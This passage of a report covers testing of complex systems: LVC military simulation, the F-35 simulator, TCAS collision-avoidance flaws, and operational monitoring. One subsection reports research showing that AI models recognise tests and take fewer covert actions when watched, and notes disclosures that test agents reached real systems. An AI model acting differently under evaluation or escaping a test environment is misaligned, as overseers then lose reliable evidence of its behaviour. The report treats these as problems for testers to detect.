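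The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook classifies elements mainly by equipment. It defines live elements as actual systems in real surroundings, virtual elements as simulated systems that "often" involve a person, and constructive elements as emulated or modelled systems in a synthetic environment. Under these definitions, the drone is live, but the software in the simulated aircraft could be virtual or constructive. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) stays closer to the older scheme. In that paper, the actual vehicle is live, simulated vehicles that testers steer are virtual, and those that steer themselves are constructive.

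| Who or what decides | What it flies | Traditional definitions | 2025 guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot | Real aircraft | Live | Live |
| A pilot | Simulated aircraft | Virtual | Virtual |
| A model of a pilot | Simulated aircraft | Constructive | Constructive |
| The real autonomy software | Simulated aircraft | Unclear | Virtual or constructive |
| The real autonomy software | Real aircraft | No category | Live |

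Knowing exactly which parts of a test were real is more useful for judging its result than knowing whether the testers called it live, virtual or constructive. Running real software in a simulated aircraft provides evidence about the software's decisions, but very little about the engine or the camera. Even a fully live test can leave out the aircraft that will finally carry the software. The guidebook recommends trying autonomy software on substitute aircraft first, starting with one as simple as a foam hobby plane and moving up to the X-62A, a modified fighter, but it warns that the results may not carry over to the final aircraft.

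### Joining the elements

All the elements need a common clock and the same scenario, including the terrain, the weather, the starting positions and the rules for deciding what a weapon hits. A purely constructive simulation can run much faster than real time, but a pilot or a real aircraft cannot, so one live or virtual element limits the whole test to real time. The hundred computers that simulated 3 million hours in 30 hours would have simulated only 3,000 if each had a pilot attached.

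The elements exchange positions and events in standard message formats. Two common standards are Distributed Interactive Simulation, in which simulators broadcast what their vehicles are doing, and the High Level Architecture, in which each simulator subscribes to the data it needs. Test ranges often use a third, TENA. When elements use different standards, a gateway translates between them.

Simulators that share a data format can still have incompatible models. Suppose the battery's simulator includes a ridge that is missing from the aircraft's. The pilot sees the battery and fires, while on the battery crew's screens the ridge still hides the aircraft. Every message arrived in the correct format, but the engagement could not have happened in any real landscape. *Autonomous and Composable M&S System of Systems* (Mittal, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) treats exchanging data between simulators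 as a solved problem and making their models fit together as an open one. The framework it describes, built at the American research organisation MITRE, easily accepts programs that only receive data from a simulation. When a program also contributes data, its owner has to negotiate with the others about what the data mean. The owners of a system of systems therefore have to cooperate on the simulation as well as on the systems themselves.

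Delay is a further source of error. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 50 metres in the 0.2 seconds that a position report might take to arrive. Receiving simulators usually compensate by assuming that the aircraft has kept its speed and direction. If it has just begun a hard turn, with a sideways acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, the remaining error is

½ × 50 × 0.2² = 1 metre

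After a two-second break in the link, however, the error is about 100 metres, and one simulator may record a hit where another records a miss. Testers also have to measure the delay on every link, or they may blame the battery for a late identification that the test network caused.

### A real aircraft among simulated ones

Scheidt and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, built a system called TACE that puts a real autonomous vehicle among simulated friends and enemies. During a flight it repeats the following steps:

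1. A ground computer simulates the other aircraft and vehicles. Each has its own model of sensors and communications, and acts only on what it could have seen or been told.
2. The ground computer estimates roughly which of them the real aircraft might detect, and sends only those over a radio link.
3. A program on board models the aircraft's sensors in more detail and passes the resulting readings to the autonomy software.
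4. The autonomy software chooses an action, and the real aircraft carries it out in real wind.
5. The ground computer receives the aircraft's new position, and the simulated vehicles respond to it.

Because of the last step, a simulated enemy can follow the real aircraft when it turns away, as a recorded one could not.

Autonomous software can also make decisions that endanger people on the range. TACE therefore includes a second program, the watchdog, which is a form of runtime assurance. Before the flight, testers define forbidden areas, a minimum distance from other real vehicles and a maximum bank angle, and they can change the areas during the flight. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the watchdog overrides the autonomy software and can, for example, make the aircraft circle in a safe place. Because the watchdog runs on board, it still works when the radio link fails.

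The radio link gives priority to safety messages, followed by sensor data and position reports, so an emergency stop waits for at most one other message to finish. Scheidt and colleagues say both that the link stores messages during a break in the connection and that it drops less important ones. The difference matters for the simulation because a stored position is out of date when it arrives.

The team first flew TACE at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. Scheidt (2016), in *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems*, reports five test events there in January and February 2014, using a small hand-launched aircraft. A model helicopter and a ground vehicle were the other real traffic. The team wrote scenarios that would lead the autonomy software to break the limits, and reports that the watchdog corrected the violations. In one flight, the aircraft kept clear of the real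 vehicles while interacting with a simulated one. These tests are good demonstrations that the method works, but the team does not report the numbers of attempts and failures needed to estimate its reliability.

TACE also leaves two gaps in the evidence. The simulated vehicles reach the autonomy software without passing through the real camera or radar, so a flight cannot show whether those sensors would have detected them. And once the watchdog takes control, the test doesn't reveal what the software would have done next. If the watchdog takes control in 10 of 100 flights and the other 90 succeed, the software's success rate over all 100 without the watchdog could have been anywhere from 90% to 100%.

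### Checking a simulation against reality

Armed forces check a simulation in three stages before they rely on it. Verification establishes that the program correctly implements its designers' model, for instance that it calculates a missile's drag from the right formula. Validation establishes that the model is close enough to reality for a particular purpose, for instance that the simulated missile goes where a real one does. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulation for that purpose. A simulation accredited for training pilots may still be unsuitable for measuring how often a missile hits.

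More detail does not always make a simulation more valid. Scheidt argues that a simulation for testing a vehicle's autonomous decisions must be at least as detailed as the descriptions the vehicle reasons with, but that these are usually simplified. If the vehicle's software treats every aircraft as a point with a speed and a type, modeling the wings exactly adds nothing to a test of its decisions.

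The most direct form of validation is to run the same scenarios live and in simulation. Suppose the testers of the air-defence network run 40 engagements both ways, matching the conditions as closely as they can. The simulated network succeeds in 38 of them and the real one in 35. Two engagements fail both ways, and three succeed in simulation but fail live. If S is 1 for a simulated success and 0 for a failure, and L is the same for the live run, the mean difference is

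mean(S − L) = 3/40 = 7.5 percentage points

The testers have also run 10,000 other simulated engagements, of which 94% succeeded. They correct this figure by subtracting the mean difference:

94% − 7.5% = 86.5%

The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 4.2 percentage points. The 40 live runs alone would give a success rate of 87.5% with a standard error of 5.2 points. To reach 4.2 points without simulation, the testers would need about 63 live runs. The 10,000 simulated runs therefore replace about 23 live runs, which is useful but much less than their number suggests.

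Running more simulations would hardly help. With 10,000 runs, chance adds an error of only about 0.24 points to the simulated success rate, and a million runs would reduce that to 0.024. But every run contains the same mistake, so without the correction the estimate would stay near 94% however many runs were added. Measuring that mistake better requires more matched runs. Three disagreements in 40 matched runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true gap of 1.6 to 20.4 points, assuming that the simulation never fails where the real network succeeds. The real success rate could therefore be anywhere from 74% to 92%.

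The correction also depends on the conditions of the matched runs. Suppose six of the 40 involved jamming and all three disagreements occurred in those six. The gap is then 50 points with jamming and zero without it. If half of the 10,000 simulated engagements involve jamming, the right correction is 25 points, not 7.5, though this estimate is based on only six jamming runs.

This creates a problem for military simulations, because they are most useful in conditions that nobody can reproduce live. Models of the enemy are especially hard to validate. Scheidt considers statistics about autonomous systems in combat invalid without an accurate model of how the adversary makes decisions. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) want armed forces to adopt methods proven in cars and factories, including testing by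 simulation, but accept that these methods still need to be validated against an adversary.

### The F-35 simulator

The American F-35 fighter is the best-documented case. Its operational testers had to see how it performed against a modern enemy's air defences in realistic numbers, which no open-air range could provide. They planned 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots fly simulated F-35s running the aircraft's actual mission software against computer-generated threats, so the simulator combines virtual and constructive elements. In 2020 the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) called it the only place other than actual combat to evaluate the aircraft adequately.

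By then the simulator was already more than three years late. DOT&E expected the missions to take place in mid-to-late 2021. The 2021 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the chapter on the aircraft in DOT&E's annual report, gave no date. A year later DOT&E reported an estimate of the end of August 2023 and considered even that date at risk. Engineers kept finding deficiencies in the simulator, and according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*, disputes over software rights and licences added to the delay.

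The Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production in December 2019. Navy Times' *DoD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023) attributes the repeated postponements to the simulator, but that explains only part of the delay. The last open-air trial, a missile shot that had to wait for corrected aircraft software, did not take place until June 2021, so operational testing could not have finished earlier even if the simulator had been ready. The simulator accounts for the 27 months of delay after that.

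On 1 September 2023 the F-35's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations." DOT&E counted 65 remaining deficiencies in the models of the F-35 and of other friendly and enemy systems, and in the simulated battlefield. It reviewed the testers' proposed workarounds and approved the scored missions: 11 against enemy aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. After years of preparation, pilots flew these missions in less than a month, finishing on 21 September according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre.

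Schmidt (2024), then the Director, told Congress that the operational testing had been adequate to evaluate the aircraft. It included 89 open-air missions and 75 live weapon events as well as the 64 simulated missions. But the assessment of the aircraft's own performance is in a classified report. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* describes a censored copy that the advocacy group obtained, with the overall conclusions blacked out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the F-35 did against the simulated defences or how much the 65 deficiencies mattered.

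The readable parts describe several failures of real aircraft. Test teams struggled to get four F-35s of the same type into the air together because so many needed maintenance, and the gun missed its targets because of faults in its design and installation. A mission simulator would not show either problem unless someone had modelled it. This is a good reason to keep live tests even when a simulator can present a more realistic enemy.

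The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024. The manufacturer had by then delivered more than 900 aircraft, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

The accreditation is also tied to a particular version of the aircraft. The next software version to undergo simulated missions first flew in December 2021 and needs a new aircraft model in the simulator. In 2024 DOT&E expected that model to be accredited in fiscal year 2026. In the following year's chapter, *F-35 Lightning II*, DOT&E moved the date to early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The simulator would then be ready about five years after the software first flew, whereas Sofia and colleagues want military software to change within days or hours.

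Validating the simulator also requires live flights. Schmidt told Congress that data from instruments on open-air ranges were essential for checking it, but in 2020 DOT&E had found little effort to plan flights that would collect such data for new software. Validation will take more work as the simulator adds other aircraft. A second site in Nevada is due to combine up to 12 F-35 cockpits with four for the F-22 fighter. Each type has its own software versions, so testers will have the same problem of many configurations in the simulator as in the real force.

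### Systems that behave differently when tested

Comparing live and simulated runs assumes that a system does not change its behaviour because someone is testing it. Volkswagen violated this assumption by selling diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers, partly from how little the steering wheel moved. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road.

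In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen models met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it on ordinary roads. Portable instruments carried in the cars showed that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and the other 5 to 20 times. Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes. In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to do it.

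AI models can recognise tests without being programmed to. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognition matters when it changes behaviour, and researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found in the same year that models took fewer covert actions when aware of being tested. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

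The effect on a test score can be large. Suppose an agent follows its instructions in 99% of the tests it recognises and in 90% of all other tasks, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Its score is then

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%

It would follow its instructions only 90% of the time in service. More tests of the same kind would estimate the wrong figure more precisely, as with the biased simulation.

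A system under test may easily recognise an LVC test because simulated sensor readings are often cleaner than real ones. Testers can check this by training a simple classifier to tell simulated readings from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the system might too. The most reliable comparison uses real readings from ordinary use, such as those recorded on the road.

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that agents in tests had reached real systems, so the border between live and simulated elements also needs protection. A simulated enemy aircraft that leaked into the real air picture could cause a battery outside the test to fire. One safeguard is to mark every simulated message so that real weapons ignore it. But the system under test must not be able to read the mark, because the mark would reveal which aircraft were simulated.

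## Finding behaviour that no record contains

In a mixed test environment, the investigators of the shooting can recreate the moment before the launch, change one factor and rerun events from there. By comparing the outcomes, they can learn what difference that factor made, which no log contains.

Restarting from the same state also saves testing. When testers compare two versions of a system under the same simulated weather and the same enemy moves, luck affects both results alike and mostly cancels out. If single results have variance σ² and the paired results have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

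2σ² × (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, testers need a fifth as many runs as with independent samples. To detect a five-point improvement in a team of AI agents, they would need about 313 tasks per version instead of 1,565. But testers cannot reset people. A crew that has been through an engagement will expect it the next time, so testers need a fresh crew or must accept a less precise comparison.

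Testers can also remove constituents to see which ones compensate for each other's loss. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated raids the complete network fires at 2 friendly aircraft. Without the radar aircraft it fires at 5, without the naval radar at 4, and without both at 40. If the two losses did not interact, the last figure would be 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The other 33 mistakes occur because each radar normally compensates when the other is missing. If at least one of the two had always been present in operation, no record would contain these mistakes.

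Adding constituents is just as easy. A computer can simulate as many batteries and aircraft as there were in the 2003 war in Iraq. Testers can also simulate events that have not happened yet, such as an attack with a new kind of jamming or the introduction of a software version due for release next month. They then have far more possible runs than they can carry out, so they need a method for choosing among them.

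### Choosing the runs

In a designed experiment, testers vary many factors at once in a balanced pattern and use regression to separate their effects. They begin by choosing a measure of the whole, for example the percentage of raids in which the network stops every missile and harms no friendly aircraft. They list the factors and pick an orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of settings occurs equally often. After the runs, they fit

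y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where y is the measure and each x is −1 or +1 for the two settings of a factor. They drop the factors whose coefficients are close to zero and repeat the experiment on the others with more settings.

The earlier table of four tests for a radar, a missile battery and an aircraft is such an array. Suppose every configuration succeeds in 90% of raids, except that the new radar and the new battery together succeed in only 60%. The four tests give 90%, 90%, 90% and 60%. The regression then estimates that the new radar and the new battery each lower the success rate by 15 points, and that the new aircraft raises it by 15. It predicts 75% when all three are new, but the true rate is 60%. Four tests are too few to separate the aircraft's effect from the interaction between radar and battery. Small designs are therefore good for finding which factors deserve attention,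 but can be quite misleading about why they matter.

The Department of Defense also recommends automated searches for outliers and boundaries. Outliers are results far from the mean or median, and boundaries are places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the result. Suppose the battery holds fire when the aircraft's identification arrives at once and fires when it arrives two seconds late. A program tests a delay of one second, then repeatedly tests the middle of whichever half contains the change. Ten runs locate the boundary to within about 0.002 seconds, and the testers can use their few live runs near that delay. But if the boundary lies above one second, the program will never test a delay of 0.3 seconds and would miss an isolated failure there, caused perhaps by two messages arriving at the same instant.

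Fault injection tests the links between constituents. Testers measure how the network normally behaves, then delay, drop, duplicate, reorder or corrupt the messages on one link while watching the whole network. They keep watching after they remove the fault, because an overload can continue after the fault that triggered it is gone, as in a metastable failure. Testing five kinds of fault on each of the 28 links between the eight constituents takes 140 runs. Testing every combination of two faults on different links takes 9,450, which is easy in simulation but infeasible on a test range. The Department of Defense calls the wider method failure path testing and warns that it can miss failures that do not show immediately.

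In large-scale runs, a program draws thousands of situations from a statistical model of traffic or combat and counts how many end badly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) distinguishes such runs, which aim at a realistic estimate of risk, from encounters that engineers design to make a system fail. Engineers expect failures in the designed encounters and study how those failures happen.

### A search for a missing ship

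In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025) tried designed experiments on an uncrewed rescue vessel from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. In the company's simulator, the vessel received a distress call and had to detect a ship that might be up to 4 km from the reported position. The engineers listed 12 factors that could affect the search. Six were outside the vessel's control: wind, waves, visibility, and the missing ship's position, heading and speed. The other six included the resolution of the vessel's camera.

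The engineers started with two settings for each factor and made 16 runs instead of the 4,096 needed to test every combination. Six of the factors had an effect. Next, they gave the six outside factors five settings each and made 25 runs with each camera resolution. The vessel missed the ship once with the low-resolution camera and seven times with the high-resolution one. The experts then chose conditions in which they were unsure of the result, and the engineers made groups of eight runs around those conditions. In one group with the high-resolution camera, six of the eight runs failed. When the engineers tried all 64 combinations in that area, 40 failed, a rate reasonably close to that of the smaller group.

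They made 259 runs in total, whereas testing every combination at each stage would have taken 52,315. According to Haugen and colleagues, starting from the best conditions and changing one factor at a time would have found none of the failures. The 64 runs also revealed interactions among several factors, which the smaller designs could not separate.

One failure with the low-resolution camera is harder to interpret. When the engineers shifted all six outside factors slightly around it, every run failed at a shift of 0.08% of each factor's range, and none failed at 0.16%. They had been investigating an area of 10% on either side and put the probability of failure there at 0.8% to 1.6%, which matches the ratio of the widths along one dimension. If the region of failure were equally narrow in all six dimensions, it would fill less than a ten-billionth of the area, and eight runs would almost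 never hit it. Either there are very many such regions, or this one is narrow in some directions and long in others.

Haugen and colleagues use "emergent" for combinations of conditions that unexpectedly lead to failure. The missing ship was independent of the rescue vessel but did not react to it, so the study is a better trial of the search method than of interaction between constituents. Haugen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for systems that are not safety-critical.

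### Two aircraft descending together

There is much richer evidence on TCAS II, the collision-warning device aboard both aircraft at Überlingen. Each unit tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If it detects a collision risk, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the two units coordinate over a data link so that their instructions are opposite. Different airlines own the aircraft, each crew decides whether to obey, and a controller on the ground may be telling one of them to do something else.

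In January 2000, European authorities began to require version 7.0 of TCAS II, an airborne collision avoidance system. This version allowed the units on two aircraft to reverse their instructions if one crew went the wrong way. To prevent unnecessary reversals, its designers let a descending aircraft's unit switch to "climb" only when that aircraft was at least 100 feet above the other. If both crews descend from the same height at similar speeds, neither aircraft gets that far above the other, so neither unit can switch to "climb". EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a guide for pilots from the European air traffic organisation, lists this flaw as a contributing factor in two accidents, over Yaizu, Japan, in 2001 and Überlingen in 2002, where the aircraft collided.

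Engineers working for EUROCONTROL had found the flaw by simulation in early 2000, when they knew of no real case of it in version 7.0 (Arino, 2003, *EMOTION-7 Final Report*). They used encounter models, which are tables of how often aircraft meet at various heights, speeds and angles. The European model came from about a year of French and British radar data (Chabert, 2004, *SIR Final Report*). A program used the tables to generate 50-second encounters in which the aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It then simulated the instructions the two units would give their crews and how the crews would respond.

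The engineers counted near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the number with TCAS divided by the number without it, so a ratio above 100% means that the device makes matters worse. These are the results when one crew does not follow its instructions:

| Encounters simulated | Version 7.0 | First repair | Improved repair |
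|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in which a reversal occurs | 224.6% | 129.3% | Not reported |
| All, European model | 19.0% | 18.2% | 16.8% |
| All, international test model | 11.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

In encounters where reversals occurred, TCAS more than doubled the risk. The engineers also ran version 7.0 with reversals switched off, and the risk ratio rose to 424.8%, so removing them would have been worse. In October 2000 they proposed the first repair, which would make a unit reverse earlier if its own crew was disobeying.

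### What monitoring and the collision added

The simulations assumed that crews would sometimes fly against their instructions. EUROCONTROL's engineers spent the next two years showing the American regulator that this was realistic, using real cases they found in airline reports and radar recordings. By July 2002 they knew of six such cases, including Yaizu and Überlingen.

Over Belgium in July 2001, one crew descended although its unit had instructed it to climb, while the other crew correctly followed an instruction to descend. The aircraft passed 108 feet apart vertically. The engineers fed the recorded radar tracks into their simulator, where version 7.0 reversed the instructions one second before the closest approach, too late for anyone to react. They then simulated two changes. With the first repair, the reversal came ten seconds before the closest approach. When both simulated crews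 obeyed their original instructions, the aircraft passed more than 1,000 feet apart.

At Überlingen a year later, the two units gave their instructions seven seconds after the controller had told one crew to descend, and 36 seconds before the aircraft collided. The units did not reverse their instructions. The repair had been proposed about 20 months earlier, and Chabert says it could have allowed a reversal. In version 7.0, only the unit with the lower transponder address in each pair could start a reversal, so the first repair would have helped in about half of such cases.

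The engineers drew partly on records of real cases to improve the repair. In several cases, both units predicted that the aircraft would pass very close vertically, so the engineers made this prediction a reason for reversing. The unit with authority could then reverse even if its own crew was obeying. Work alongside the collision inquiry also drew attention to failed reversals when only one aircraft has a working unit. The engineers made many slightly altered copies of known cases, and checked the repair for side effects on more than 1,000 real encounters.

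Monitoring also exposed a problem with the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always means that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some crews did the opposite. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) dates the discovery to 2003. That year, an Airbus over France was climbing at 3,300 feet a minute when its TCAS unit instructed the crew to reduce the rate to 1,000. The crew increased it to more than 6,000 and came within 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally of another Airbus. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports that several airlines checked their flight data and found that crews had responded the opposite way to nearly 5% of these instructions.

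### The risk estimate and the long wait

Chabert and Drévillon estimated the danger from the reversal flaw mainly from records. One large airline had reported two cases in 422,661 flight hours. In eight known cases, the aircraft had passed on average 223 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles, or 4,861 feet, apart horizontally. Comparing these distances with the limits for a near collision, and assuming that one near collision in ten is a real one, they calculated the probability of a collision in each case as

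(100 / 223) × (500 / 4,861) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0046

Multiplying by the airline's rate gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or one every four years at Europe's 12.5 million flight hours a year. Including the misunderstood instruction raises the total to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, or one collision every three years. That total was more than 25 times the tolerable rate for such equipment.

The estimate is rough because the airline's rate is based on only two cases. Its 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the observed value to 3.6 times it, so the reversal flaw alone might cause anything from one collision a year to one in 30 years, even if the rest of the calculation were exact. Counting collisions in the records would have given a much worse estimate. One of the eight cases had zero distance in both directions, and was presumably Überlingen. Taking one in eight as the probability of a collision would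 predict about seven collisions a year, which did not happen. That proportion is too high because people always notice a collision, whereas many near misses never enter the records.

The simulations were more useful for judging the remedy. Chabert and Drévillon calculated the collision risk as the proportion of upgraded aircraft rose from 0% to 100%, and expected one collision every 12 years once the whole fleet had version 7.1. This version contained the improved reversal rule and replaced the misunderstood instruction with "Level off, level off". FlightGlobal quoted the European Commission as accepting an "urgent need" to upgrade the whole fleet. Yet the European Union did not publish the requirement until December 2011. It applied to new aircraft from March 2012 and to all others from December 2015, according to EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012).

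Almost 16 years had passed since the first simulations. Simulation had given early warning and a way to test repairs, but records showed that the flaw occurred in service and how often. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) likewise says that operational experience had forced engineers to re-evaluate the reversal logic. Better test methods would not have prevented most of this delay, because the engineers had a repair to propose within a year.

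### Flying by day and simulating by night

Testers of autonomous vehicles are trying to connect simulation and real operation much more closely. OmniCAV, a British project that Moylan (2020) describes in *Never feed it after midnight*, built a detailed digital copy of a 32 km road loop in Oxfordshire. Its engineers chose test scenarios from accident records, insurance claims and a systematic analysis of how the vehicle's control could fail. That analysis produced more than 3,000 scenarios for the driving system and more than 5,000 for the brakes. The team planned to validate the simulator by replaying real drives in it. Moylan does not report how many failures were found, so the scenario counts measure only the size of the search.

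The American military has tried a faster cycle. In July 2026, Military Times reported former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's account of a flight he took in an F-16 modified with AI. The testers collected data during the flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and repeated the flight the next day. If each simulation took one processor a minute, finishing them in eight hours would require about 2,100 processors, which is practical.

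In such a cycle, the flight provides real data on the aircraft and the air, and the simulations explore far more situations than anyone could fly. However, software adjusted in a simulator may come to exploit the simulator's errors, and only the next day's flight can check for this independently. After 100 days, the testers would have 100 million simulated flights but only 100 real ones, perhaps each with a different version of the software.

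Kendall also said that in simulated battles, pilots accompanied by uncrewed combat aircraft were heavily defeating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters. The report gives neither the number of battles nor any details of the simulated enemy, so it is hard to know how much weight his claim deserves.

### What the makers did not put in

The makers of a simulation write its rules, but running it can reveal consequences they did not foresee. Anyone who had put the two booksellers' pricing rules into one program would have seen a price of millions of dollars, though neither rule contains such a figure. Similarly, in the case of the reversal flaw, the engineers knew the 100-foot rule and knew that a crew might obey a controller instead of its TCAS unit, and they discovered by simulation what happened when the two were combined.

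Simulation can therefore reveal unknown interactions only between known rules. Chabert's simulated pilots responded normally, slowly, aggressively or not at all. None misunderstood an instruction and did the opposite, because nobody had modelled that mistake, and simulating more encounters would not have produced it. By 2008, after airlines had found real cases, Chabert and Drévillon were able to include opposite responses to 2% of the instructions concerned.

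An unknown rule appears only when a real person or system is present. Testers can sometimes arrange this without live operation by putting real crews in flight simulators. If crews misunderstand 5% of the instructions, 60 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one mistake. But crews may be more careful when they know someone is watching, and testers cannot bring in a real enemy or the unwritten habits of every other owner, so only live operation reveals these. Moylan accepts a similar limit for road vehicles, where a digital copy exposes emergent behaviour less effectively if its makers have overlooked some of the systems and interactions on the real road. Arino recommended in 2003 that EUROCONTROL keep monitoring TCAS after the project ended, partly because future changes in air traffic operations could affect how well the device worked.

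## Building testing into operating methods

Live operation reveals behaviour that no test environment contains, but only if someone collects the evidence and acts on it. An owner can leave this to engineers who attach monitoring software once the system is in use. The alternative is to write the work into the operating methods, meaning the concept of operations, procedures, tactics and training by which people use the system. The concept of operations matters most here, because it describes what a system is for, who runs it and who decides what during a mission. For the air-defence network, its writers could deal with late identifications in advance:

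| What the writers settle | Example |
|---|---|
| What to record | The radar and the battery log the time of every identification and keep the logs for 90 days |
| Who reviews it | A small team at the command post compares the two logs every week |
| What triggers a retest | More than 1% of identifications take over half a second, or either owner installs a new version |
| Who may restrict use | The air-defence commander can order crews to confirm each target by voice |
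| Who may stop use | The commander or the duty safety officer can switch off automatic firing |

Engineers who added monitoring later could find the same delays. But by then the radar's owner might have overwritten its logs, the crews would never have practised confirming targets by voice, and nobody would have reserved a simulator for a retest. A commander might also doubt that an engineer's graph was reason enough to restrict a working weapon. Resolving these problems takes time, and the network stays in use meanwhile. If they are settled in advance, the reviewers and the simulator cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

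Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, found a "general disconnect" between the design of autonomous systems and the writing of their concepts of operations. Armed forces usually fit unmanned systems into concepts written for crewed ones. Ilachinski objects that this imposes human limits on machines that do not share them. This practice probably also hides a gap in testing, because a concept for a crewed aircraft can rely on the pilot to notice and report odd behaviour, and an unmanned aircraft has nobody aboard to do so.

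The same study argues that no single certification can cover a system that learns from experience. Such a system needs periodic retesting, at intervals that depend on its history and its missions. Ilachinski had already written this in a longer report, *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017). He does not connect retesting with the gap in concepts of operations, but the two are closely related, because the people who plan the missions are the ones who know when the interval should be shorter. They would also have to keep the concept of operations up to date. By his figures, an American military system took 91 months on average to get from the first study of alternatives to initial use, so a concept written at the start of that period would be more than seven years old when the system entered service.

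In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need "post-acceptance testing" after deployment. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, analysis of operational data, and red teams, groups that try to make the system fail. It warns that such testing takes staff and money, may disrupt operations and creates stores of sensitive data. Contracts and current policy also do not always support it. The guidebook is not a directive and deliberately leaves out who is responsible for what, so a programme could follow all of its advice and still have nobody with the authority to act on the results.

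### Recording by the system itself

The first step in the working cycle is to record data. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an Institute for Defense Analyses study, recommends that nearly every autonomous system have a built-in infrastructure for recording data (BIRD). At a minimum, it saves the system's inputs and the actions that followed. It should also save intermediate steps, such as how the system classified an object before choosing an action.

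Human observers cannot do this job, partly because there is too much to write down and partly because their descriptions can miss differences that matter to the system. An observer might describe two situations as "aircraft approaching from the north", although the sensor readings differed enough for the system to treat them differently. The system's behaviour would then look random. According to the Department of Defense, intermediate steps can also show whether a mistake came from a coding error, a weak algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor, though they may still not make an AI component understandable.

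The volume of data can be a problem. If a network runs 500 two-hour missions a week and each produces a megabyte a second, it generates 3.6 terabytes a week. Porter and colleagues suggest recording almost everything during early testing, then only a core set of variables after deployment, with the option to switch others back on when investigators need them. The owner should also keep full records from a random sample of ordinary missions to compare with the failures.

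A BIRD includes the secure channels and storage that bring the data to the people who need them. An enemy who could read the data might work out how the system makes decisions, and one who could alter the data might corrupt its future training. Altered records can also mislead AI models used to review them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of AI judges by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to sorting records than to certifying a system.

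### Comparing the record with a baseline

A baseline has to include normal variation. Richard and colleagues suggest measuring this by running the system many times on the same task, with the same model version, tools and initial memory. Reviewers then need a rule for deciding when the deployed system's results have moved outside the range of normal variation.

Suppose the air-defence network carries out 500 missions a week and normally has one incident, for example an engagement that a crew had to abort. If incidents are independent and average λ a week, the probability of exactly k in a week is

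P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The reviewers raise an alarm when a week has five or more incidents. At the normal rate of one incident a week, this happens in 0.37% of weeks, so a false alarm occurs about every 270 weeks, or once in five years. Suppose an update doubles the rate to two a week. Five or more incidents then occur in 5.3% of weeks, and the alarm takes 1/0.053 ≈ 19 weeks on average. By then, there have been about 38 incidents, half of them due to the update. If the network has 12 constituents that each change every 90 days, about 18 more updates have arrived, and any of them could have caused the increase.

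Lowering the threshold to four would cut the average wait to seven weeks, but there would be a false alarm every year. The better remedy is to stop throwing away the evidence from earlier weeks. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running score S. Each week the reviewers add the number of incidents x, subtract 1.5, which is halfway between the normal rate and the doubled one, and reset the score to zero if it has become negative:

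S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − 1.5)

They raise an alarm when the score reaches 5. If five consecutive weeks bring 2, 3, 1, 4 and 3 incidents, the weekly scores are 0.5, 2, 1.5, 4 and 5.5, and the alarm sounds in the fifth week, although no single week had five incidents. This chart gives a false alarm about once every 274 weeks, almost the same rate as the simple rule, but it detects a doubled incident rate after 9.4 weeks on average instead of 19.

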